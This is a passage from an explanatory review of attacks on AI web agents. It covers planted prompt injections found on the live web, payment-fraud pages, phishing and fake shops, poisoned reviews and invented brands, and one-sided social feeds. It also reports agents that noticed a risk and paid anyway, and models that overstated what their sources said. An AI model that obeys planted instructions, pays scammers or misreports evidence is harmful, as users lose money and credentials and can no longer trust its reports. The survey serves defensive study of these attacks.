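The researchers warn that the figures for HTML and raw responses are low partly because long pages caused failures in models that couldn't take in that much text. These failures explain only a little of the difference. Counting only usable answers raises the HTML figure from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below 3.9%. Models that read snapshots also complied only 1.1% of the time, even though snapshots rarely failed.

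The real gap could be even wider, because converting a page to text should also drop whatever was in its header. In some of the plain-text trials, the model may therefore never have received the planted instruction.

Agent developers therefore have good reason to preserve a page's structure. But the benefit may be smaller for comments than for the text in this test, because a comment in plain view has no hidden formatting to mark it as suspicious. The structure can still show the model that the words are in a comment box, but the researchers did not measure how much that helps.

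The closed-source models pointed out the planted text in about 25% of their trials, and the small models in about 5%. In six trials, a model recognised the instruction but followed it anyway. In one of these, the model switched its answer to German, as instructed.

Together, the two halves of the study suggest that accidental hijackings are very rare. An agent that opened pages at random from the archive and read them as snapshots would find a planted instruction on one page in 124,000 and obey one on roughly one page in 11 million. But attackers choose where to post. Someone who wants to reach headphone buyers will comment in a busy thread about headphones, where agents shopping for them will read it.

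Attackers can also write something more effective than a copied sentence. Villa and Tan's deceptive pop-ups, for example, fooled an undefended agent in most runs. Khodayari and colleagues think the fixed, generic wording of most planted text helps explain its modest success, and they don't expect that to last. Their test also covered only summaries. It gives no evidence that a model that follows a planted instruction to answer in German would also open a mailbox or pay for something.

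### Eleven days on a live website

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (Monperrus, 2026) tested planted instructions on real visitors. For eleven days in April 2026, pages on Monperrus's personal website carried one of three invisible instructions, which the server picked at random. Each was a request for any AI agent reading the page to send its name and a code identifying the instruction to a logging address.

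The log recorded 48 requests from outside. Eleven contained the code, but none of those also contained a name. Most of the eleven came from visitors that identified themselves as crawlers from OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu.

Monperrus treats the eleven as partial successes, which may be generous. OpenAI's crawler left the name blank or sent back the placeholder instead. A program that visited every web address it found on a page would do the same, without a model following the instructions. Monperrus concluded that this was how the crawler from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, behaved, and the same could be true of OpenAI's. The best hint of a model at work came from Baidu's crawler, which once gave its name as Claude, but that request lacked the code.

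The trial ended early because an unknown third party reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a policy violation. It was a small experiment on crawlers, which have no access to anyone's mailbox. Still, it tested what visitors do after they read the text, which a scan of web pages cannot test.

### What security companies have detected

Google's April announcement came with its own scan, also based on Common Crawl. Google used software to search for known phrases, had its Gemini model assess whether each passage looked out of place, and had people review the results. The phrase search mostly found educational material about prompt injection, a problem Khodayari and colleagues also had.

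Some of the genuine cases were pranks, and some were helpful notes from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include extra context. Others promoted a business or were meant to drive agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google labelled planted instructions as malicious if they tried to steal or destroy data. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some of the attempts to steal data asked the AI to gather credentials and email them to the attacker. Google found few attempts at theft, and they were cruder than the methods security researchers had published in 2025. It thought attempts to destroy data, such as requests to delete every file on the user's computer, were unlikely to succeed.

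The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several thousand. Google labels text "malicious" based on what it asks for, regardless of who wrote it, and believes that most of the writers were individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It still expects attacks to become more frequent and more skilful, because agents are now worth attacking and criminals can use AI to lower their costs.

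Google's findings agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues, which is reassuring. But both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases, so they would miss the same kinds of planted instructions, and neither result independently confirms the other.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases of planted instructions from its own monitoring of the web. Several were attempts to obtain money, including through a donation, a paid subscription, the purchase of a pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* and the Zscaler findings that Mascellino reported also describe payment fraud.

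The most carefully made of Unit 42's examples was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its author had made 24 attempts to plant an instruction, using a range of hiding methods. The target was an AI system that checks advertisements for fraud, rather than a shopper's agent, and the text tried to persuade it to approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad checker in real use.

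Unit 42 also rates severity by the text's intended effect, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no system that could do so ever reads the page. Attempts at data destruction made up 14.2% of its detections, and attempts at unauthorised payments made up 6.2%. The largest group, at 28.6%, was attempts only to produce irrelevant output.

Unit 42 found 37.8% of planted instructions in visible text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible ones, or 1.5% of their larger collection. Half of that collection was in headers, which explains part of the difference. The two teams also drew on different pages and defined visibility differently. By either figure, a filter that looks only for hidden text would miss some planted instructions, probably including most of those in comments, since few sites let commenters change how their text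 appears.

Researchers also disagree about how organised the people planting these instructions are. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but no evidence of coordination. Reuse alone is weak evidence of an organised group, because people copying a well-known phrase from a blog post would leave the same pattern.

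Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports the steepest increase. Check Point, a security company, inspects the prompts that reach its customers' AI systems, including any web pages or documents they contain. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything it observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long prompts more often contain outside content, so Check Point considers the rise consistent with indirect prompt injection becoming "an operational threat". Its summary of the findings more cautiously describes the technique as "becoming more operationally relevant".

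The careful version is better because length is only a rough guide to where a text came from, and a detection shows that a filter raised an alarm, not that there was an attack or that it would have succeeded. Check Point also says that prompts got longer over this period as customers gave agents more web pages and documents to read. A filter that inspects more text per prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm, which could account for some of the rise.

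The report also cites the roughly 15,300 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found as a sign that these attacks have moved into "routine use". It mentions that website owners and marketers wrote some of them. But thousands are copyright notices, privacy requests and traps for bots, and counting those as attacks makes the web sound more dangerous than the study found it to be.

### Criminal tools and the missing victims

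Criminals have begun to sell software for planting instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes advertisements for these tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Sellers also plan to put these instructions into online advertisements, which would let them appear on legitimate websites. None of the four products Proofpoint lists generates comments or reviews.

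Some of the advertised tools look poorly made. One puts its instruction in a part of the PDF that, in Proofpoint's view, an agent may never read. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and has not yet seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. When Cybersecurity Dive covered the findings in August, Proofpoint's Yaniv Miron said that an agent following the instructions in such a message could lead to harms such as stolen credentials or malware on the user's device. The advertisements show that someone is trying to sell these tools, but not that anyone has bought or used them.

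The large counts all come from scans of web pages, which record what people wrote, or from filters, which record what arrived. Neither shows whether an agent obeyed the instructions or whether anyone lost anything. Companies that run browser agents could find out more easily, because they can compare what an agent read with what it did next. Without such figures, the Bankrbot theft remains a rare documented loss, and the attacker addressed Grok directly instead of waiting for an agent to come across the text.

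Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. It expects more criminals to target agents as agents become more common and have access to more that is worth stealing.

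## Do agents fall for scam links, fake shops and phishing?

Criminals deceive people with fake shops and with phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to collect passwords. An agent that lands on one can lose its user's money too, even if the page contains no text written for AI. For example, an agent might buy the $59 headphones as asked, but from a fake shop, so the money goes to a thief.

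Scam links, fake shops and phishing pages mislead an agent about which site it is on or whom it is paying, so defences against planted instructions can miss them. A fake checkout page contains no commands aimed at AI for a detector to find, and an agent that follows only its user's instructions will still pay, because the user told it to buy something.

### Guardio's three tests of Comet

In August 2025, Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, tried three tricks on Perplexity's Comet browser. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes the results.

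For the first test, Guardio's researchers used an AI website builder to make an imitation Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent put a watch in the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and placed the order without asking. In others it refused, or stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but doesn't report the number of runs or how often each outcome occurred, so the failure rate is unknown. The agent also didn't choose the shop, because in Guardio's scenario the user had already reached it through a misleading advertisement or search result.

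The second trick was an email made to look like it came from an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. It linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link without a warning, prompted the user to log in, and helped fill in the form. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reported that Comet itself entered a username and password, but in Guardio's own account the user still took part. That user had not seen the sender's address or the link, and had some reason to trust a page that their own assistant had opened.

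The third trick did use a planted instruction, which was invisible to people, on a fake page that asked visitors to verify they were human. Comet clicked a button and downloaded a file, which was harmless in the test. Guardio does not report how many times it ran the email or verification page tests.

Perplexity has since added defences. By November 2025, Comet needed the user's explicit permission to log in or complete a purchase, according to *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). The company also built BrowseSafe, a detector for planted instructions, which it says is over 90% accurate (The Decoder, *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, 2025). BrowseSafe applies to the verification page. The permission step applies to the shop and the bank, but it helps only if the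 user notices that the site isn't really Walmart's or Wells Fargo's.

Blocklists of known scam sites don't depend on the user's attention, but they are slow to add new ones. Google Safe Browsing, the list active in Comet, blocked neither Guardio's shop nor the phishing page. According to research cited in *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes 4.5 days on average to do so. When LayerX compared browsers' built-in phishing protection, Microsoft's Edge did best, with 54% accuracy, and Comet was far behind.

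Another defence keeps passwords away from the model. With 1Password for Claude, the user approves each login and the password manager fills in the details, so the agent never sees them. Comet was still vulnerable to a persistent scammer in Guardio's 2026 follow-up, *AgenticBlabbering*, where it flagged three versions of a phishing page but gave its user's login details to the fourth.

### Pages that try to make agents pay

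Guardio staged its tests, but Zscaler and Forcepoint found pages on the live web that combine a planted instruction with a request for money. Zscaler's main example, published in July 2026, imitates the documentation of a Python software library. According to Mascellino, the page tells agents working on a coding task that they must buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Human developers who open the page see the same options to pay by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced ten software repositories from the same source, each linked to a similar site.

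Zscaler tested the page on an agent that had tools for browsing and paying and no spending limit. It ran the agent with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money was at risk. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requests, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. SC Media reported that none matched the requested sum, and Zscaler's Amit Banker told the outlet that the sum may be deliberately small, to stay within the spending limits people typically set for agents. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so it can't show whether anyone paid. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*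 (2026) states that the pages caused financial losses, but an AI wrote that summary, and Zscaler documents no loss.

Two of the ten planted texts that Forcepoint published in April 2026 also concern payments. One specifies a $5,000 PayPal transfer, and the other directs donations to a Stripe payment link. An agent that checked only whether it was on a reputable payment site would find nothing wrong with either. Forcepoint says in its conclusion that every case ends in a real-world action, but it describes no agent that obeyed and no payment that went through. So neither company has shown that an agent in real use lost money to these pages.

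### How often do scams work on agents?

Wu and colleagues provide the best recent figures. Scam sites disappear quickly, so the researchers collected reports of them, recovered pages from the live web and from archives, and rebuilt 363 sites as working copies in 26 languages. They added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. In each run, an agent starts on one of these sites with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. A run counts as a deception if the agent takes the final step on a scam site, such as paying or submitting a password, whatever it tells the user afterwards.

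The scams succeeded in 492 of 2,262 runs, or 22%. The rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In most of the other runs, the agent stopped and warned the user. Each model completed at least 94% of its tasks on the legitimate sites, so the low scam rates weren't simply due to excessive caution. At least four of the six models come from their makers' smaller, faster lines, so the most capable models may fall for fewer scams.

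The agents guarded secrets much better than money. They went ahead in 28% of runs where the scam required a payment, but in only 2% where it required passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

In 220 of the 492 deceptions, the agent mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent booking a rental questioned a $150 deposit that would go to a private individual and, according to the site, would not count towards the rent. It then sent the deposit. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually said they did so because the user had asked, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. On the headphones errand, such an agent might take "under $100" as permission to add a $30 "activation fee" to a $59 purchase.

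The same models identified 97% of the scams when the researchers asked them directly whether a site was legitimate. The researchers also tested three of the models with one sentence added to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams. Deception on payment tasks fell from 34% to 2%, while completion on legitimate sites fell by about three percentage points.

That is a large gain for one sentence, but the test made scams easier to spot than they often are. Every scam site displayed a warning sign before the final step, and the researchers had to add that sign on about half of the sites. A real scam shop that takes the money and sends nothing may show no warning sign.

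Other studies found that agents gave away secrets far more often. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on four models a user's personal details and sent the agents to 91 fake sites. Without guidance on privacy, the agents submitted critical details, such as a password, payment card or social security number, in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. The strongest guidance told agents to stop before submitting anything and consider whether the site was safe. Even then, agents that had called a site suspicious submitted critical details in 35.9% of sessions.

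Some of these sites also contained planted instructions, which may have raised the rates. But *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve models on simple sites without such instructions, and agents still gave away private data, even when told not to. Newer models may be more careful. In ScamWorld, credential phishing worked on Claude Haiku 5.5 in only 8% of runs, although those sites were different from the ones that fooled Haiku 4.5.

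The password manager company 1Password tested eight models in 30 workplace scenarios, with a simulated inbox, browser and password vault. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, reports safety scores from 35% to 92%. In most scenarios, the danger comes from "faithfully following the user's request" rather than from a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but it typed the user's password into a fake version of the company's login page before pointing out that the address was wrong. A short security guide raised every model's score to almost 95% or higher.

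The dangerous links in Meller's scenarios arrive by email, and ScamWorld starts with the agent on the scam site, so neither test measures how often an agent would follow a scam link in a forum reply.

### Misleading design, with people for comparison

Legitimate businesses also mislead visitors with design tricks called dark patterns, such as ticking the box for extra insurance in advance or making the button that closes an advertisement hard to find. Unlike the scam tests above, two studies of dark patterns gave people and agents the same tasks, but the studies reached different conclusions.

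Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 700 tasks for *DECEPTICON*, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Every task contained an avoidable trick. On the generated sites, the tricks worked on agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, but on people in only 31%. The researchers recruited 200 people without telling them about the tricks.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted tricks into 55 live websites, mostly shops. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the tricks, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The study detected no overall difference between agents and people.

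People fell for about a third of the tricks in both studies, and the agents used several of the same models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the disagreement probably comes from the tricks. DECEPTICON put most of its tricks on AI-generated websites, whereas Guo and colleagues put theirs on live sites. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents in DECEPTICON also did much worse than people on the copies of real sites.

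In SusBench, the results varied widely with the type of trick:

| Type of trick | Avoided by people | Avoided by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 66–100% |
| Advertisement disguised as part of the page | 60% | 45–84% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden costs or choices | 18% | 8–15% |

Some agents did better than people on the two kinds of advertisement. Agents that received the page's elements as well as a screenshot avoided at least 93% of the pop-ups, perhaps because they could identify a close button that was hard to see. Agents that received only screenshots did worse on pop-ups but avoided 84% of the disguised advertisements. These differences were not statistically significant for any single type of trick. The participants were also a fairly strong comparison group, since their median age was 25 and they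 typically shopped online every week.

### Do agents check what a careful person would check?

Agents often receive a site's address, which a careful shopper checks first, but they seldom rely on it. When Wu and colleagues hid the address from three models, the results barely changed. Only 3.2% of the agents' warnings cited the address alone. The agents mostly judged a site by the content of its pages, which the scammer controls. Opus 4.6 could read an address correctly, but it did so after it had submitted the password.

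Checking a site's *reputation* requires looking beyond the site. Wu and colleagues allowed two models to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs. But outside information can help a lot. Zscaler tested the same 26 models on a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden text that described it as trustworthy. When the models also received the official site, none accepted the fake. Without it, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

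Offers that were too good to be true sometimes encouraged the agents instead of making them suspicious. In one of Meller's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a Dyson vacuum cleaner at 80% off from a fake clearance shop, gave the shop the card details and congratulated the user on the timing. In ScamWorld, five of the six models put $200 into an investment that promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days.

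The evidence on urgency is mixed. Roy and colleagues compared fake sites that differed only in whether they used urgency cues such as countdown timers, and found no clear effect on how often agents gave up personal details. In DECEPTICON, urgent messages steered agents in 50% to 88% of attempts, compared with 23% for people. Both results can be true, because a message that an item is about to sell out may change which product an agent buys without making the agent more likely to reveal personal details.

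People don't always check these things either. Participants in SusBench often said they dismissed pop-ups and similar designs as fast as they could, without reading them. An agent is more likely to read small print. In one ScamWorld run, a user asked for an online course advertised with a one-time payment. The agent opened the terms, found a membership that would renew at $29 a month, and stopped before paying.

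## Can reviews and feeds sway an agent without giving it an order?

Even an agent that reads carefully can buy the wrong headphones if the reviews are false. Manipulation without instructions changes what the agent believes about the options without changing the user's goal.

A detector that looks for commands has nothing to find in a review that sways an agent without giving one. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this with false safety warnings that looked like ordinary reviews of travel services. Across four models, the warnings led the agent to recommend the attacker's listing for 60.4% of requests, nearly as often as planted instructions did (66.0%). The researchers also tested two existing detectors on both kinds of text. One missed every warning but only 54% of the planted instructions, and the other missed 78% of the warnings but only 16% of the instructions.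 The warnings also worked on four commercial browser agents reading a live test page, in 20% to 100% of trials depending on the product.

### Products that do not exist

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed firms that post fake reviews so that AI assistants will recommend a client's brand. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's demonstration, in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread made-up expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed Apollo-9 among their top choices. These firms call their work generative engine optimisation, a term that also covers honest efforts to make a page easier for AI systems to find and cite.

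For *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved ten web pages for each of 225 shopping queries, mostly in Chinese, and replaced the leading real brand on some pages with an invented one. They changed nothing else on the pages, so only the swap could explain a change in the recommendation. When they altered the top three pages, the twelve models they tested recommended the invented brand in 42.7% of cases on average. The rates ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most vulnerable model.

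With only the first page altered, the rate ranged from 2% to 27%. Altering a single page lower in the results had almost no effect. Luo and Chen ran this single-page test on six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and only for electronics and home appliances. Those were the safest categories in the larger test, so 27% may understate the risk elsewhere. With three altered pages, the models recommended an invented brand in 23% of cases for phones and computers but in 82% for restaurants. They did so least often in categories where they already rated the same real brands highly. Headphones have famous brands, which should lower the risk, though less so for cheap headphones.

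In more than half of the queries, the top search result came from a site where any account holder can write. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also both praised an invented brand of screen protector with claims that were not in the altered pages, such as that technical communities frequently recommend it. A user reading such an answer would see more agreement than the agent had found.

### One comment in a popular thread

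Luo and Chen started from pages already in the search results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines how a stranger's text gets into those results. Deep-research agents run many searches and write a report with citations. For many topics, these seemingly varied searches keep returning the same few Reddit threads and wiki pages, however the user words the question.

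The researchers intercepted the search results of three open-source agents and added one short sentence promoting an invented product, service or restaurant to the extract from one such page. They posted nothing online. The search returned that page in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, the agent named the invented option in 38% to 51% of its reports, which comes to 22% to 37% of all runs. The agents were more cautious about an unknown cryptocurrency than about an unknown roadside-assistance company.

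After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already trying the attack on their communities, and they changed how they moderate. The researchers then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements. In 10% of cases, the resulting report mentioned a nonexistent compound. Nobody has measured how often the real attempts succeeded or how quickly moderators removed them.

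### Ten turns of scrolling

The attacks described so far all involved a lie. In *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (first version May 2026), Usman, an independent researcher, tested whether a one-sided selection of ordinary opinions could also change an agent's decision. The agent scrolled through a social feed for ten turns and then made a decision. Only the posts varied, while the model, its persona, the topic and the final question stayed the same.

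Usman ran this experiment 2,785 times on four open models from three labs. In the clearest cases, a one-sided feed raised the share of runs that ended in a particular decision from 5% to 100%. Some of the decisions affected security, such as whether to remove an approval step before new software goes live. Models did not give up positions they held firmly, and a frontier model (one of the most capable available) kept its original answer.

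Peer reviewers pointed out that the opposing feeds differed in tone, relevance and origin as well as in the side they took, so any of these differences could have caused the shift. In October, Usman (2026) published a much revised version, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, with new experiments and narrower claims.

The new posts argue about remote work, and Usman matched the two sides so that their opinions were equally strong and their language equally heated. The agent plays an undecided professional in their thirties. It reads five posts per turn, likes, shares or skips each one, and finally recommends a policy for a company. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, recommended mostly remote work in all 50 runs after a balanced feed. After a feed of 40 pro-office and 10 neutral posts, it switched to a mix of office and home in 34 of 50 runs.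 Changing the order of the posts made no significant difference to its recommendations. Gemma 4, a small Google model, recommended the mix every time, regardless of the feed.

The choice of posts swayed one model but not the other, and their order alone swayed neither. The revision also withdraws the general claim from May about when a feed can overturn a model's default.

Usman then tested seven other open models on six workplace decisions and found large differences between them. A short test with five posts from each side was a good guide to the effect of 45 different posts. For three models held back for the final check, it predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 sizeable shifts. Developers could use such a test before releasing an agent, but a pass would not prove much, because the test's cut-off missed four of the 13 shifts.

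Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, built on GPT-5.6. None of their 18 results showed a statistically significant shift after 45 one-sided posts. Each result came from only 20 pairs of runs, so the test could have missed moderate effects, but none showed a reversal like Llama's.

This is one author's work on one topic, and most of the models were small. Gemma 4 wrote all the posts and was also one of the models tested, and no human readers checked that the two sides were equally persuasive. Still, the results fit with those of Luo and Chen. A capable model's training data already includes a lot about remote work, so fifty more opinions add little. Even strong models relied on the pages' claims about newly invented brands, which their training data didn't cover.

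### Ratings, position and boasts in test shops

In experiments, shopping agents responded to much weaker signals than a false review. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, and recorded what the agent bought.

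They analysed the purchases with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score, *U*, by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each feature. The probability that the agent buys a product is *e*<sup>*U*</sup> divided by the sum of *e*<sup>*U*</sup> for all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, which made the agent about 3.4 (*e*<sup>1.224</sup>) times as likely to buy a product there as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

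Higher ratings, more reviews and an "Overall Pick" label helped a product, while a "Sponsored" label hurt it. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. The researchers also had an AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the agents. This raised a product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, though the gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

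Position mattered a lot in the study by Allouah and colleagues, whereas order had no clear effect on Usman's agents. The two tests measure different things, because Allouah and colleagues moved the products the agent chose between, while Usman moved the arguments it read beforehand.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft in which AI agents bought from restaurants and building contractors run by other agents. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented large numbers of happy customers or spread fear about their rivals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models were more easily swayed.

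However, every model in that market had another weakness, a bias toward the first offer it received. The agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. A restaurant gained more by answering quickly than by lying about an award. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats overcoming this kind of order effect as a precondition for measuring a model's real preferences.

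Position and labels also sway people, but perhaps less than they sway agents. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that cues which slightly shift human choices have larger effects on models, for better and for worse. Both shop experiments date from 2025, and Allouah and colleagues found that a single update to Gemini reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. The exact figures are therefore out of date, and a seller who tunes a listing to one model may have to start again after the next release.

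### When does persuasion become an attack?

These experiments measure how much an agent's choice changes, but honest reviews should change it. If forty buyers report that a headband snaps, an agent that ignores them is doing its job badly. Usman makes the same point about feeds. Agents should update on relevant evidence, and a changed choice does not by itself show that anyone deceived them.

Some cases are easy to judge. Nobody can honestly recommend Apollo-9. Thirty reviews from one seller are deceptive even if every sentence is true, because the agent mistakes them for the experiences of thirty buyers. A description the seller openly signs is advertising, and rewriting it to appeal to AI agents is ordinary marketing if it stays accurate.

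Selective ranking is harder to judge because every shop and social network decides what to show first, often in its own interest, and each post may be sincere. Usman sees a security problem when the agent or its developer treats such a selection as representative. That seems right, and it makes the developer partly responsible. A one-sided feed would do less harm to an agent that also looked for opposing views.

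An honest review and a bought one can be identical word for word. They differ in who wrote them, whether they are true and why the agent is seeing them, and a detector cannot determine any of this from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues tried detectors that flag unnatural language and found that the planted comments were slightly more fluent than genuine ones, so a filter of that kind would remove the wrong posts.

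### Comparing sources

Researchers have tested several ways to make agents seek a second opinion on doubtful reviews, or rely less on text that anyone can write.

| Remedy | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only brands the model would have named without the web pages (Luo and Chen) | Removed the invented brand in 95% of cases | Lost 68% of honest recommendations |
| Accept only brands that appear on at least four of ten pages (Luo and Chen) | Removed the invented brand in 90% of cases | Lost 63% of honest recommendations |
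| Show the model professionally edited pages first and user-written ones last (Luo and Chen) | Cut recommendations of invented brands from 50.4% to 42.1% | Lost no honest recommendations |
| Drop user-written pages (Zhang and colleagues) | Kept out planted comments on the blocked sites | Lost genuine community experience |
| Require independent support before rejecting an option on safety grounds (Zendel and colleagues) | Cut attack success from 68.4% to 3.6% of requests | Not measured |

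The two strictest filters would make an agent nearly useless for shopping and would shut out small and new manufacturers, whose products few pages mention. Dropping user-written pages barely changed the reports' quality scores from Zhang and colleagues' automated grader, but the researchers doubt that it can detect the loss of first-hand experience. Someone who asks an agent to read a forum thread wants that experience.

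A general warning to be sceptical is very easy to add, but test results conflict on whether it helps. Bi and colleagues gave ten agents such a warning and tested them on pages promoting invented brands. On the most convincing pages, it cut the share of runs in which the agent recommended the brand from about 51% to 39%. In Luo and Chen's test, a similar warning raised the rate by 10.5 percentage points on average and by 24 points for closed models. Usman's warning that a feed might be one-sided had no reliable effect.

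Luo and Chen think their warning made models pay attention to a brand they would otherwise have passed over. Another explanation is that the warning told models to look for agreement between sources, and the three altered pages agreed. Luo and Chen's models also had to work from ten fixed pages, while Bi and colleagues' agents could search again and open other pages. The same difference may explain why step-by-step reasoning hurt two small models in Luo and Chen's test but helped two models in Bi and colleagues'.

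Zendel and colleagues tested a narrower rule. The agent may mention a safety warning that appears in only a few sources, but it must find independent support before it rules out a provider. It must also distrust warnings from accounts that resemble one another in wording or timing. Agents still cited the false warning in nearly every answer, but they rarely acted on it. The test covered three models and 450 answers.

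The attacker in that test did not know about the rule or try to get around it. An attacker who did know could fake the corroboration, and Bi and colleagues' results suggest that this would help. They presented the same false claim as a bare assertion, as part of a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent support such as ratings and certificates, keeping the number of false pages the same. Agents that had received the warning recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of runs with the bare assertion, 36.3% with the guide or review, and 38.6% with the apparent support.

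The agents checked the better-supported claims about as often as the others. When warned, they looked up the brand and opened a fresh, independent page in about 17% of runs in all three conditions, compared with about 2% without a warning. Checking changed their conclusions less often when the false claim came with apparent support, although few runs allow a direct comparison. The extra checking also increased the amount of text the agents processed by about a quarter.

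Agents can detect a problem and still fail to act on it, as in the scam tests, where they questioned a deposit and then paid it. In *Sell Me This Stock*, investment agents received manipulated data from their tools. A check against one frontier model's own knowledge flagged the tampering in 99% to 100% of turns, but the agent still recommended unsuitable investments as often as before. Asking an agent to verify its own advice also failed, because it consulted the same manipulated data. The study recommends checking against a source that the agent cannot influence.

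For reviews, the platform could be such a source. Zendel and colleagues note that review sites found long ago that they could not catch fakes from the wording alone, so they turned to reviewers' behaviour, such as which accounts praise the same products within a few days of each other. On data from the review site Yelp, this worked much better than analysing the language. An agent reading a page usually sees a username and a date, while the platform has the account's full history. Zendel and colleagues suggest giving agents access to such signals, but did not test this. Access would make convincing fake reviewers harder to create, but not impossible, and the user would have to trust the platform to report honestly on its own sellers.

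Even if an agent could tell perfectly which reviews were independent, a strict rule requiring more than one source could stop it from acting on a true warning. The first buyer to report that a pair of headphones overheats is a single source, so the agent would mention the warning but might still order the headphones.

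## What happens when agents read posts written by other agents?

Agreement between accounts is poor evidence when one person can run all of them. This became a problem on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought in March. People could read the site, but only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote.

### Reading on a timer

Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an always-on personal assistant. Owners signed their agents up by giving them files from Moltbook with instructions for using the site and checking in regularly. The security company Tenable described agents checking in every four hours, while Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* gives a default of 30 minutes.

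At each check-in, a Moltbook agent fetched a batch of posts, and its model decided whether to reply, vote or write something new. According to Tenable, private messages needed the owner's approval, but most other functions did not. The agent read strangers' posts around the clock, usually with nobody waiting for a result, whereas someone who sends an agent to buy headphones wants an answer and may notice if it is strange.

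Many of these agents also had access to their owners' accounts. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) lists email, calendars and workflows among the things people delegated to OpenClaw agents. With permission, the agents could change files and run commands on a computer. Anyone who hijacked such an agent through a Moltbook post might gain whatever access it had elsewhere.

### How a planted instruction could spread

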